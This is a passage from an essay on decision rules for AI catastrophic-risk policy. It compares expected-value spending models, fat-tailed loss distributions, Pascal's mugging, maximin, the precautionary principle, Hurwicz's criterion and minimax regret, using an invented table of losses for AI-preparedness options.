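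The package also includes surprisingly little spending on AI. Shulman and Thornley list about $320 billion of spending. Up to $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to defences against pandemics. Unlike the AI spending, the pandemic spending can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost per year.

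In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) looked at AI alone. He began with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

That would be the right amount to spend only if spending removed the whole risk. Jones therefore assumes that spending x reduces the chance of extinction to

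δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. In his main case, the danger arrives once, after ten years. The initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This puts no value on future generations.

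Jones also ran the model 10 million times with settings drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

The zeros matter as much as the average. The model recommends spending nothing when, roughly,

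(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × (years until the danger) × (value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, in years of GDP) < 1.

In the main case this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best level of spending is zero. If the risk is 2%, the best level is 23% of GDP. Informed people's estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe range from about 0.1% to 20%, so the model could support either doing nothing or a wartime-scale mobilisation, depending on the estimate used.

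Nobody has good data on how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Jones lets the share of risk that spending a year's GDP would remove vary from 0% to 99%. This reflects the uncertainty, but it also means that the average partly depends on the range he chose. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that calculations of this kind assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives. I am less confident in the 8% than in the claim that some spending is worthwhile at a 1% risk.

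Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that the risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, since they have less reason to invest in a future that may not arrive. A greater threat therefore weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. This may help explain why societies neglect such dangers, but a government that copied this impatience would do less to prevent extinction as the risk grew.

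### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

Price (2023) proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This rule follows from the expected value formula. If a planner ignores any danger whose expected loss is below K, they can ignore a disaster of size L only when its probability is below K/L, so the threshold for a disaster a thousand times worse is a thousand times lower.

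Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude standard: commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

It isn't clear what should count as a flight for AI. A limit of 1 in 10 million per model release is very different from the same limit per century, and no forecaster has a record long enough to show that a risk is that small. By this standard, AI risk would stay on the agenda indefinitely. That seems right for deciding whether to investigate it, since investigation takes few resources. But it doesn't follow that a government should accept the 4,000 loss from heavy restriction, because wrongly restricting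 AI also does harm.

### Does a planner always have a probability?

All these calculations need probabilities, and many people doubt that anyone can supply them for AI. Friedman and Savage answered that people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. The Dutch book argument goes further and is meant to show that it is irrational to do without consistent probabilities.

Suppose one ticket pays $100 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050, and another pays $100 if it doesn't. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance of happening and a 90% chance of not happening should be willing to pay $20 for the first ticket and $90 for the second. Together the tickets cost $110 and pay exactly $100, so the buyer is certain to lose $10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. People can avoid it by making their probabilities obey the usual rules, such as that the chances of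 an event happening and not happening add up to one.

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that officials cannot avoid betting on AI risk. A regulator who does nothing about AI is betting that precautions would cost more than they are worth, and society loses if the bet is wrong. Psychological biases distort people's probability estimates, but the paper points out that they also distort rules of thumb about precaution, so officials should try to make better estimates. It proposes that US agencies use numerical cost-benefit analysis even for extreme risks, and includes a draft amendment to Circular A-4, the White House's guide to analysing regulations.

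Officials have to choose, but their choices show very little about how likely they think catastrophe is. In the invented example, buying the resilience package is consistent with any p between 0.86% and 80%. Acting on a probability also doesn't make it a good estimate. A sceptic who gives catastrophe 0.1% and safety 99.9% is as safe from a Dutch book as a pessimist who gives them 20% and 80%. So is someone who would buy the catastrophe ticket for $1 or sell it for $20, but wouldn't trade at any price in between. The Dutch book argument is a good reason to avoid contradictory estimates, but it doesn't help a regulator choose among consistent ones.

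### When the expected loss has no limit

Expected value can also fail because the worst outcomes are so bad that their small probabilities don't offset them. Human heights don't vary enough to include such extremes. The tallest person on record was 8 ft 11, and nobody needs to plan for someone of 20 ft. Share prices vary more widely. Phillips-Robins notes that between 1871 and 2021 the S&P 500's largest monthly fall was 26% and its largest rise was 50%. If its monthly changes had followed a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same average and spread, the extremes would have been around 15% and 16%. Distributions in which extreme events are this common have "fat tails". The distributions for pandemics, wars and earthquakes have them too.

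Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how fat tails can break a cost-benefit analysis. Let people's consumption be 1 today and C in the future, and let Y = ln C. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have less, and is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. The amount of consumption worth giving up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is then

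E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where β allows for impatience. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this works out as β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), an ordinary finite number.

But nobody knows s for the climate two centuries from now, so researchers must estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. Once they allow for their uncertainty about s, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a very low Y now shrinks only like |Y|^−(n+k), where k reflects what they knew beforehand. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces the shrinking probability and makes E[M] infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but E[M] remains infinite for any finite n.

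Taken literally, the result would mean that people should give up almost everything today to protect the future. Weitzman doesn't take it literally, and sets a floor, D, under consumption. He ties the floor to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of losing civilisation. If that value is λ times annual consumption per person and η is 2, then D = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 100, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. With λ = 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. The floor keeps E[M] finite, but Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that E[M] grows without limit as λ does, so the answer depends on where the floor is set.

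The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too special to cover most uncertain situations. He developed the reply in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If the probability density of consumption c shrinks like c^k as c approaches zero, expected utility is finite whenever risk aversion η is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite with η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with η = 3.5 and k = 1. So a fat tail makes expected utility infinite only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Weitzman gets a stronger result partly because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme collapses far more likely.

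Nordhaus then looked for such a tail in the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Large falls in output were common, but their frequency dropped fairly quickly as their size increased, with k between about 2.3 and 4.5 depending on the sample. At k = 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, while Weitzman uses 2 in his illustrations. These records are useful evidence about wars and commodity crashes but much weaker evidence about AI, because each of these countries collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

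I think Nordhaus's better point is that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their infinite expected loss would be the same under every policy, and only the differences between policies matter when choosing one. In the invented table, the loss from a catastrophe without preparation is 10,000, but the choice between the package and restriction depends on the 1,000 that restriction saves in that column.

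Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the first version of these objections. He noted that Nordhaus's own climate model used the same kind of utility function Nordhaus was criticising for its extreme results. He also showed that a seemingly small change in how the model treats damage from very high temperatures leads to much deeper recommended emissions cuts. The infinity probably comes from special assumptions, as Nordhaus argued, but Weitzman is right that removing it doesn't make the answer reliable.

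Nordhaus suggests that planners test how much the tail matters by repeating the analysis with lower probability cut-offs. Suppose a building code considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, and so bans building within 100 metres of a fault. The planner then tries cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the tail hardly matters. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the analysis has no stable answer and the planner should not rely on it alone.

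### When tiny probabilities take over

Vast stakes cause problems for expected value reasoning even when the expected loss is finite. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a trillion lives in return. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability you give the promise, the stranger can name a number of lives large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else.

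Phillips-Robins discusses a real case from Posner, in which some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of matter that would crush the Earth into a very dense ball. At Posner's price of $600 trillion for extinction, a one-in-a-billion chance is an expected loss of $600,000, which is too small to justify banning a major scientific programme. Tiny probabilities become a serious problem for expected value when the stakes have no upper limit, for example because the planner counts every person who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on that premise, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk.

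Fanaticism can favour recklessness too. In an earlier model, Jones asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for the economic growth that AI might bring. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, a gamble with a one in three chance of extinction is worth taking in this model. *The AI Dilemma*, an explanation of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that if AI could make consumption infinite and utility had no upper limit, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

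Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Phillips-Robins sets out an argument that starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99.999% chance of saving a million. Nearly everyone prefers the second. Multiplying the chance by 0.99999 again, while making the number of lives enormously larger, looks like another improvement, and so does each step after that. After about 460,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step made things worse.

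One repair is to bound utility, which limits how good or bad an outcome can be. In Jones's model, the best choice is much more cautious when utility has an upper limit, because no amount of wealth can then compensate for a large risk of extinction. Avoiding Weitzman's infinity requires a lower limit as well. The drawback is that a planner stops caring about differences beyond the limit. If the government in the invented example counted every loss above 5,000 as 5,000, a catastrophe would look equally bad with or without the resilience package. The package would then be worth buying only if p were above 70%, instead of 0.86%. A gradual limit would distort the choice less than this abrupt one, but someone would still have to decide where it begins.

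Planners can also ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed US agencies to do. This lets them refuse the mugger, but the result depends on how they divide up the risk. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and a hazard has a 1 in 20,000 chance of striking each day. A planner who assesses each day separately will always ignore it, although it has about a 17% chance of striking within ten years. Phillips-Robins adds that a sensible threshold would differ between hazards. People might accept a 0.01% risk of a nuclear power accident but refuse a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Setting the threshold therefore requires the same estimates of probability and harm that the threshold was meant to avoid.

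A more promising repair is to distrust enormous claims. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to be mistaken than a claim that it will save ten. If the probability that a claim of N lives is true falls faster than 1/N, the claim's expected value falls as N grows, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. This works well against strangers who offer no evidence. It is less convincing for AI, where some claims come with evidence and a planner whose expectations come from ordinary regulations might dismiss a real but unprecedented danger.

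Phillips-Robins would have agencies begin with the numbers, but also give a plausible argument in words whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of a huge loss. That argument can bring back the biases the numbers were supposed to control, but it at least makes officials show which assumption the result depends on. Few disputes about AI preparedness should need this safeguard. A probability of 1% or even 0.1% is far larger than those in Pascal's mugging, and ordinary reasoning is enough to defend a measure that cuts a 5% risk to 4%. The problem arises with measures that might lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, where the claimed benefit depends almost entirely on the value somebody has placed on humanity's future.

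## When is it reasonable to guard against the worst outcome first?

A planner who distrusts every available probability can use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald defined rules of this kind in a 1939 paper, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*. He called them "minimax" because he measured losses and wanted to make the largest one as small as possible.

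In the invented example, the largest possible loss is 10,000 with no special preparation, 6,000 with the resilience package and 5,000 with heavy restriction. A government that follows maximin therefore chooses heavy restriction.

A government following maximin would still choose restriction if the catastrophe-prone future had a one-in-a-million chance, or if restriction's loss in the calm future were 4,999 instead of 4,000. Compared with the package, restriction reduces the loss by 1,000 in the catastrophe-prone future and increases it by 3,950 in the calm one. Maximin counts only the 1,000, even though people know least about the losses in the catastrophe-prone future. If more developers evaded the rules and restriction's worst loss rose to 6,001, the government would have to switch to the package.

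### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Even maximin's best-known defender thought it suited only special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would protect the worst place. He thought maximin was plausible there because the situation has three features, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*:

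- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser "can hardly accept".

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all of these conditions hold to a high degree. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a simple example. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get slapped on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should choose B, because an extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of being shot. If you knew that chance was one in ten million, A might be better.

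In 2006 Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle, under which governments should take precautions against the worst case when those conditions hold. He added a plausibility test that counts only "realistic" outcomes. Without it, people could demand precautions against any danger they could imagine. The test requires the same judgment as deciding which futures to include in the table, and it is just as vague.

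Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He thought genetically modified crops were a good case too, and Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein says the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. That should worry anyone who applies the principle to a new technology, because when nobody has yet seen what the technology can do, it is easy to believe that we lose little by being cautious.

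It is also unclear how bad an outcome has to be before people can hardly accept it. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning, with the 552 deaths on Austria's roads in 2010. Few would call the road deaths a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is any outcome worse than some threshold, whether 155 road deaths qualify depends on whether they count as one outcome or many. With AI, similarly, deaths in a disaster could come all at once, while deaths from delayed treatments would be scattered like road deaths, so officials might treat only the disaster as unacceptable even if the delays killed more people.

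*There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that no single rule or formula can capture what people mean by precaution and that a set of practices from navigation fits their intuitions better. That may be right about the meaning of "precaution", but a government still has to decide whether to restrict a technology, and it can at least use Rawls's conditions to work out what to look for.

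### Four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing, starting with the weakest.

The argument for maximin may be trivial, because Rawls's conditions describe choices almost as easy as paying one dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein accepts that real disputes are harder. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and people who eliminated the worst case from every pandemic might never leave home. To matter in practice, maximin would have to drop the condition that people care little about gains, and Sunstein doesn't find it obvious that regulators should use that version. He argues that regulators can still compare how much is at stake on each side, even without probabilities.

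Several economists objected that only people with infinite risk aversion would use maximin. Suppose option A offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome is slightly less bad, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities the chooser is assumed not to know. But he thinks a version of the objection could succeed against a planner who knows that the chance of disaster lies between, say, 0.02% and 0.05%, since that range is enough to show that disaster is very unlikely.

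Maximin requires a kind of uncertainty that wouldn't exist if Friedman and Savage were right that choices reveal probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but this wouldn't show that the dogs knew the real odds. He asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years.

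The strongest objection is that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk is above 1% and below 5%, and then they can use break-even analysis or other methods that need only a range. Sunstein largely concedes this, but adds that cases of complete uncertainty do occur, for example early in a pandemic, and that "we are living with some of them".

### What does the safer choice give up?

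Sunstein argues that before regulators follow maximin, they should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would give up by avoiding it.

Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but it makes little sense if that difference hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. Similarly, suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. A government following maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should probably allow it.

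These comparisons require rough sizes for the outcomes but no probabilities. In the invented example, the package's worst case is 20% worse than restriction's (6,000 against 5,000). To avoid the extra 1,000, the government must give up 3,950 in the calm future and 3,900 if there is a serious incident. Most people who knew nothing about the odds would probably hesitate over that trade. If the worst losses were 600,000 and 500,000, the same sacrifice would look small next to the 100,000 it could avoid.

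The drawback of maximin is easier to see when a society faces many dangers at once. Sunstein imagines a society with 10, 20 or even 1,000 hazards that could each be catastrophic, all with unknown probabilities. It also faces just as many hazards that are bad or extremely bad but never catastrophic, with known probabilities of up to 90%. The society can remove any hazard, but doing so is expensive.

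Suppose a society has a budget of 100 and faces ten possible catastrophes and ten ordinary hazards, each of which has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people. Removing one catastrophe costs 100, and removing one ordinary hazard costs 10. The society could remove all ten ordinary hazards and save 9,000 lives on average. But if all ten catastrophes could strike together, maximin implies that the society should spend the whole budget on removing one of them, because nine catastrophes are less bad than ten. It would then have no money left for the ordinary hazards, which will almost certainly kill people, and would still face nine possible catastrophes.

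If each of ten possible catastrophes would wipe out humanity, the worst case is still extinction after one of them is prevented. Maximin therefore gives no reason to prevent just one, even though doing so might make extinction much less likely. A planner who wants to count partial progress against several threats has to consider probabilities.

In an earlier article, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He named four conditions under which it is attractive:

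1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that removing them may still be worth the cost in expected value.
3. The distribution may have fat tails, so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under conditions 1 and 2, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support removing the worst case, so maximin adds little. Maximin gives distinctive advice mainly when there are fat tails or when probabilities can't be assigned. Sunstein warns that the hard cases there are those where removing a danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. He also warns about "miracles", enormous benefits whose probability is low or unknown. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, calls them "wonders" and contrasts them with catastrophes because they leave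 people wealthier and healthier instead of poorer and sicker. A regulator who worries about catastrophes of unknown probability has no obvious reason to ignore equally uncertain wonders.

### When every option is dangerous

Many environmental agreements contain some form of the precautionary principle. Under the weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to this form. The strong form requires precautions whenever an activity might threaten health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, drawn up by environmentalists, also calls for the people proposing the activity to bear the burden of proof.

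In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid a meltdown may burn more coal, which worsens global warming. A government that requires long drug trials protects patients from unsafe medicines but keeps good ones from other patients.

His example of arsenic in American drinking water shows that even a routine technical standard can leave someone who wants to avoid every possible harm with no acceptable choice. In the worst case, the old limit might have killed over 100 people a year. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Spending can also lead to deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of this effect are disputed, but the highest imply one death for every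 $7 million of regulatory cost, or almost 30 deaths for $200 million. The expense might also have led some people to switch to private wells with even more arsenic.

People often miss this because they look at one danger at a time. They also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm from a new technology but overlook the people it would have saved.

All three options in the invented example could end in catastrophe, so a rule against any option that might do so would forbid them all, even heavy restriction, and leave the government nothing to choose. Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposed a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which probabilities cannot be assigned, and suggested using maximin to choose a response. The government could then choose, because a planner can compare a worst loss of 5,000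 with one of 6,000.

However, the result depends on which worst cases the government considers. Suppose it adds a future in which a severe natural pandemic arrives and advanced AI, if widely available, finds a treatment in time. The loss in that future is 2,500 with no preparation, 2,000 with the package and 7,000 with heavy restriction. Restriction's worst loss is now 7,000, while the package's is still 6,000, so under maximin the government should now choose the package instead of restriction. Critics and supporters of restriction can therefore both use maximin to support their position if they can choose which catastrophes to include.

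### Does AI meet the conditions?

Tokson describes AI as "a prime example" of a technology that calls for maximin, because its future is uncertain and many experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He made the case more fully with two other law professors in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024). They want governments to oversee AI as a technology from the research stage onwards, in addition to regulating particular uses, but they don't want to ban AI research. Their reasons are easiest to judge against Rawls's conditions.

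**Reliable probabilities.** Nobody has a reliable probability for extinction by AI, and informed people's estimates of an existential catastrophe run from about 0.1% to 20%. That range is very wide, but it excludes both one in a billion and near certainty. Tokson uses experts' estimates of 10% or more to show that the danger is substantial, and he maintains that forecasters can estimate extinction step by step. If those numbers are good enough to establish a serious threat, they are also good enough for a rough expected value calculation, which weakens the case for setting probabilities aside. The condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable clearly fails for ransomware in hospitals, where there are many past attacks to count.

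Human extinction is about as clear a case as there could be of an outcome that people can hardly accept, and even the sceptics' 0.1% seems high enough to pass Gardiner's plausibility test. But Rawls's chooser gets a guaranteed minimum in return for caution. A single government can't guarantee that developers elsewhere will stop, so it might give up the benefits of AI and suffer the catastrophe anyway. If most developers are beyond the government's reach, the example's figure of 5,000 for the worst loss under restriction is optimistic.

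**Little to gain above the minimum.** Of all the conditions, AI fits this one worst, because its possible benefits are large. Arbel and colleagues list earlier diagnosis of disease, personalised medicine, better harvests, lower energy use and better responses to disasters, and they acknowledge that this list is too modest for highly capable AI. They wrote in 2024, and AI has advanced greatly since then. They offer four replies to people who worry that guarding against the worst outcome first would mean losing these benefits.

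They argue that many benefits bring harms with them, such as growth that puts people out of work, and that regulation need not mean a ban. The point about harms applies much better to facial recognition than to early cancer diagnosis. The point about bans is true, but it doesn't support maximin, because a government that follows maximin has to take the option with the best worst case however great its drawbacks. In the example, that means heavy restriction. Tokson praised SB 1047, a proposed California law that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction. Someone who favours a modest law because it imposes little burden and might prevent a disaster is weighing drawbacks against benefits, not following maximin.

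Their reply about the value of existing life is stronger. Human life is already extremely valuable, and people will keep inventing things without super-capable AI, so avoiding extinction may be worth an enormous sacrifice. This seems right for someone with a long, comfortable life ahead, but it is much less convincing for a patient with an untreatable disease who could die waiting for a cure.

Arbel and colleagues also suggest that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, for example if an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic threatened humanity. They acknowledge that developers held back for years might not be able to produce a solution in time, but argue that this possibility can't justify avoiding all regulation. That is a fair answer to someone who opposes any rules, but it doesn't help a government decide how strict the rules should be.

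Finally, they see a moral duty to err on the side of caution, partly because later generations can always choose to speed up. Keeping that choice open has real value, since extinction would remove it permanently. But deaths during the delay are irreversible too. To judge whether the delay is worthwhile, a planner has to compare the number of those deaths with the reduction in risk, which again requires estimating probabilities.

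So Rawls's conditions give little support to heavy restriction of AI in general, but they fit a narrow precaution much better, such as having an AI model refuse to help design a more contagious virus. Few people lose anything from that refusal, while the harm from helping the wrong person could be immense. The government still has to consider how much legitimate virologists lose.

### Giving the best case some weight

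In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for people who find maximin too gloomy but still have no probabilities. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, the chooser takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. If w is the weight on the worst outcome, an option's score in losses is

w × (largest loss) + (1 − w) × (smallest loss),

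and the chooser picks the lowest score. Setting w to 1 gives maximin. In the invented example, the scores are:

- No special preparation: 10,000w
- Resilience package: 50 + 5,950w
- Heavy restriction: 4,000 + 1,000w

The package has the lowest score when the worst outcome gets between about 1.2% and 80% of the weight, w. Restriction is the best option only when w is above about 80%.

This is almost the same as the 80% probability of catastrophe at which restriction had the best expected value. Every option in the table does best in the calm future and worst in the catastrophe-prone one, so the weight works like a probability for a planner who thinks only those two futures are possible. A minister can say that w expresses pessimism rather than a forecast, but will still have to explain why it should be so high.

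Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, calls maximin a "blunt tool" when precaution is expensive, and recommends that US agencies consider a weighted rule. Officials would have to state the best and worst cases worth considering, and how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. Farber thinks that having to explain this weight is an advantage. Politicians and journalists can understand and challenge the officials' answers far more easily than a technical model.

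The rule ignores everything between the extremes. If the package's loss in the serious incident rose from 100 to 5,900, its score would stay the same. Hurwicz showed that this follows from assumptions that sound harmless. Suppose a planner who knows nothing about the odds faces three futures. Option X loses 0, 0 and 100, and option Y loses 100, 100 and 0. Each option loses the same amount in the first two futures, so the planner may as well merge them. X then loses 0 and 100, and Y loses 100 and 0. The planner has no idea which future is likelier, so they should be indifferent between X and Y.

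By the same reasoning, reordering Y's losses to 0, 100, 100 makes no difference. But X then dominates Y, because it does better in the middle future and equally well in the other two, and the planner is still indifferent between them. A reader of *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* drew the natural conclusion that people who refuse to assign any probabilities have no principled way to weigh the middle outcomes.

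Farber also describes a version for planners who have several competing estimates of the odds. They work out each option's expected result under the most favourable and least favourable estimates, then take a weighted average of the two. Suppose the serious incident has a 10% chance and estimates of the probability of the catastrophe-prone future range from 0.1% to 20%. The package's expected loss is then between 61 and 1,245, and restriction's is between 4,001 and 4,200. The package is the better choice even if the planner puts all the weight on the least favourable estimate. If every loss in the catastrophe column were 100 times larger, restriction would be better once that estimate got more than about 19% of the weight.

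In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) keeps the middle outcomes and the probabilities but lets people give extra weight to bad results. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well. Yet she argues that governments should be very cautious on behalf of future people, whose attitudes to risk nobody knows. A driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them with broken seat belts, but can fix the belts and arrive late without asking. When deciding for strangers, we should therefore assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

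Buchak suggests a speculative limit of caring roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. Replacing the probability p of doing at least a certain amount better with p^2.5 gives weights close to this. In her climate example, an industrious policy gives future people a 5% chance of −10,000 and a 95% chance of 500, while a precautionary policy gives them a 1% chance of −10,000 and a 99% chance of 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected value, −25 against −100. With the cautious weights, the precautionary policy ranks higher, at about −248 against −764.

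The same weights change the answer for AI too, though less than maximin does. With a 10% chance of the serious incident, heavy restriction beats the package if the probability of the catastrophe-prone future is above about 47%, compared with 80% under ordinary expected value. If the catastrophe losses are 100 times larger, the weights lower that threshold from 3.8% to about 1.5%, and informed people's estimates fall both above and below 1.5%.

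## Does minimising regret give better plans?

A planner who follows maximin counts a bad outcome against an option even when no other option would have done much better. The statistician L. J. Savage criticised this pessimism in 1951, in a review of a book by Wald, and proposed a rule based on avoidable losses, as Dominitz and Manski recount. Theorists now call it minimax regret. If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in future s, the regret is

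R(a, s) = L(a, s) − (the smallest loss that any available option gives in s).

The planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the invented example, the smallest available losses are 0 in the calm future, 100 in the serious incident and 5,000 in the catastrophe-prone future, which gives these regrets:

| Option | Calm future | Serious incident | Catastrophe-prone future | Largest regret |
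|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special preparation | 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Resilience package | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heavy restriction | 4,000 | 3,900 | 0 | 4,000 |

The resilience package has by far the lowest maximum regret. Under maximin, the government chose heavy restriction because 5,000 is a smaller worst-case loss than 6,000. Minimax regret also counts the 4,000 that restriction wastes if the future is calm.

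Manski has defended the rule in publications since 2004. He finds it appealing because an option's largest regret is the most it can fall short of the best available choice, whatever happens. A government that buys the package might later discover that it wasted 50, or that restriction would have saved another 1,000, but it can't fall short by more than 1,000. The government also doesn't have to defend any probabilities. Dominitz and Manski stop short of calling the rule more intelligent than maximin or maximising expected value.

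But leaving out probabilities can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose the package cost 3,000 instead of 50 and prevented the same damage. Its losses would be 3,000, 3,050 and 8,950, and its largest regret would be 3,950, just below restriction's 4,000. Under minimax regret, the government should still buy it. But no set of probabilities would give the package the lowest expected loss at that price, because a government that tossed a coin between no preparation and heavy restriction would lose less on average in all three futures (2,000, 2,100 and 7,500).

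### How an option nobody wants can change the choice

Now add a fourth option, a full halt to advanced AI. It loses 9,000 in the calm future, 9,000 in the serious incident and 1,000 in the catastrophe-prone future. The regrets become:

| Option | Calm future | Serious incident | Catastrophe-prone future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special preparation | 0 | 100 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Resilience package | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
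| Heavy restriction | 4,000 | 3,900 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Full halt | 9,000 | 8,900 | 0 | 9,000 |

Heavy restriction now wins, even though nobody chooses the halt and the package and restriction would turn out exactly as before in every future. The halt does so well in the catastrophe-prone future that every other option now has a large regret there. The package's largest regret grows the most because it was so small before.

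The halt has this effect as long as it loses less than 2,000 in the catastrophe-prone future, however bad it is otherwise. It could lose 9 million in the calm future instead of 9,000, and the planner would still choose restriction. Planners who use expected value or maximin don't have this problem, because adding an option never changes how they rank the existing options.

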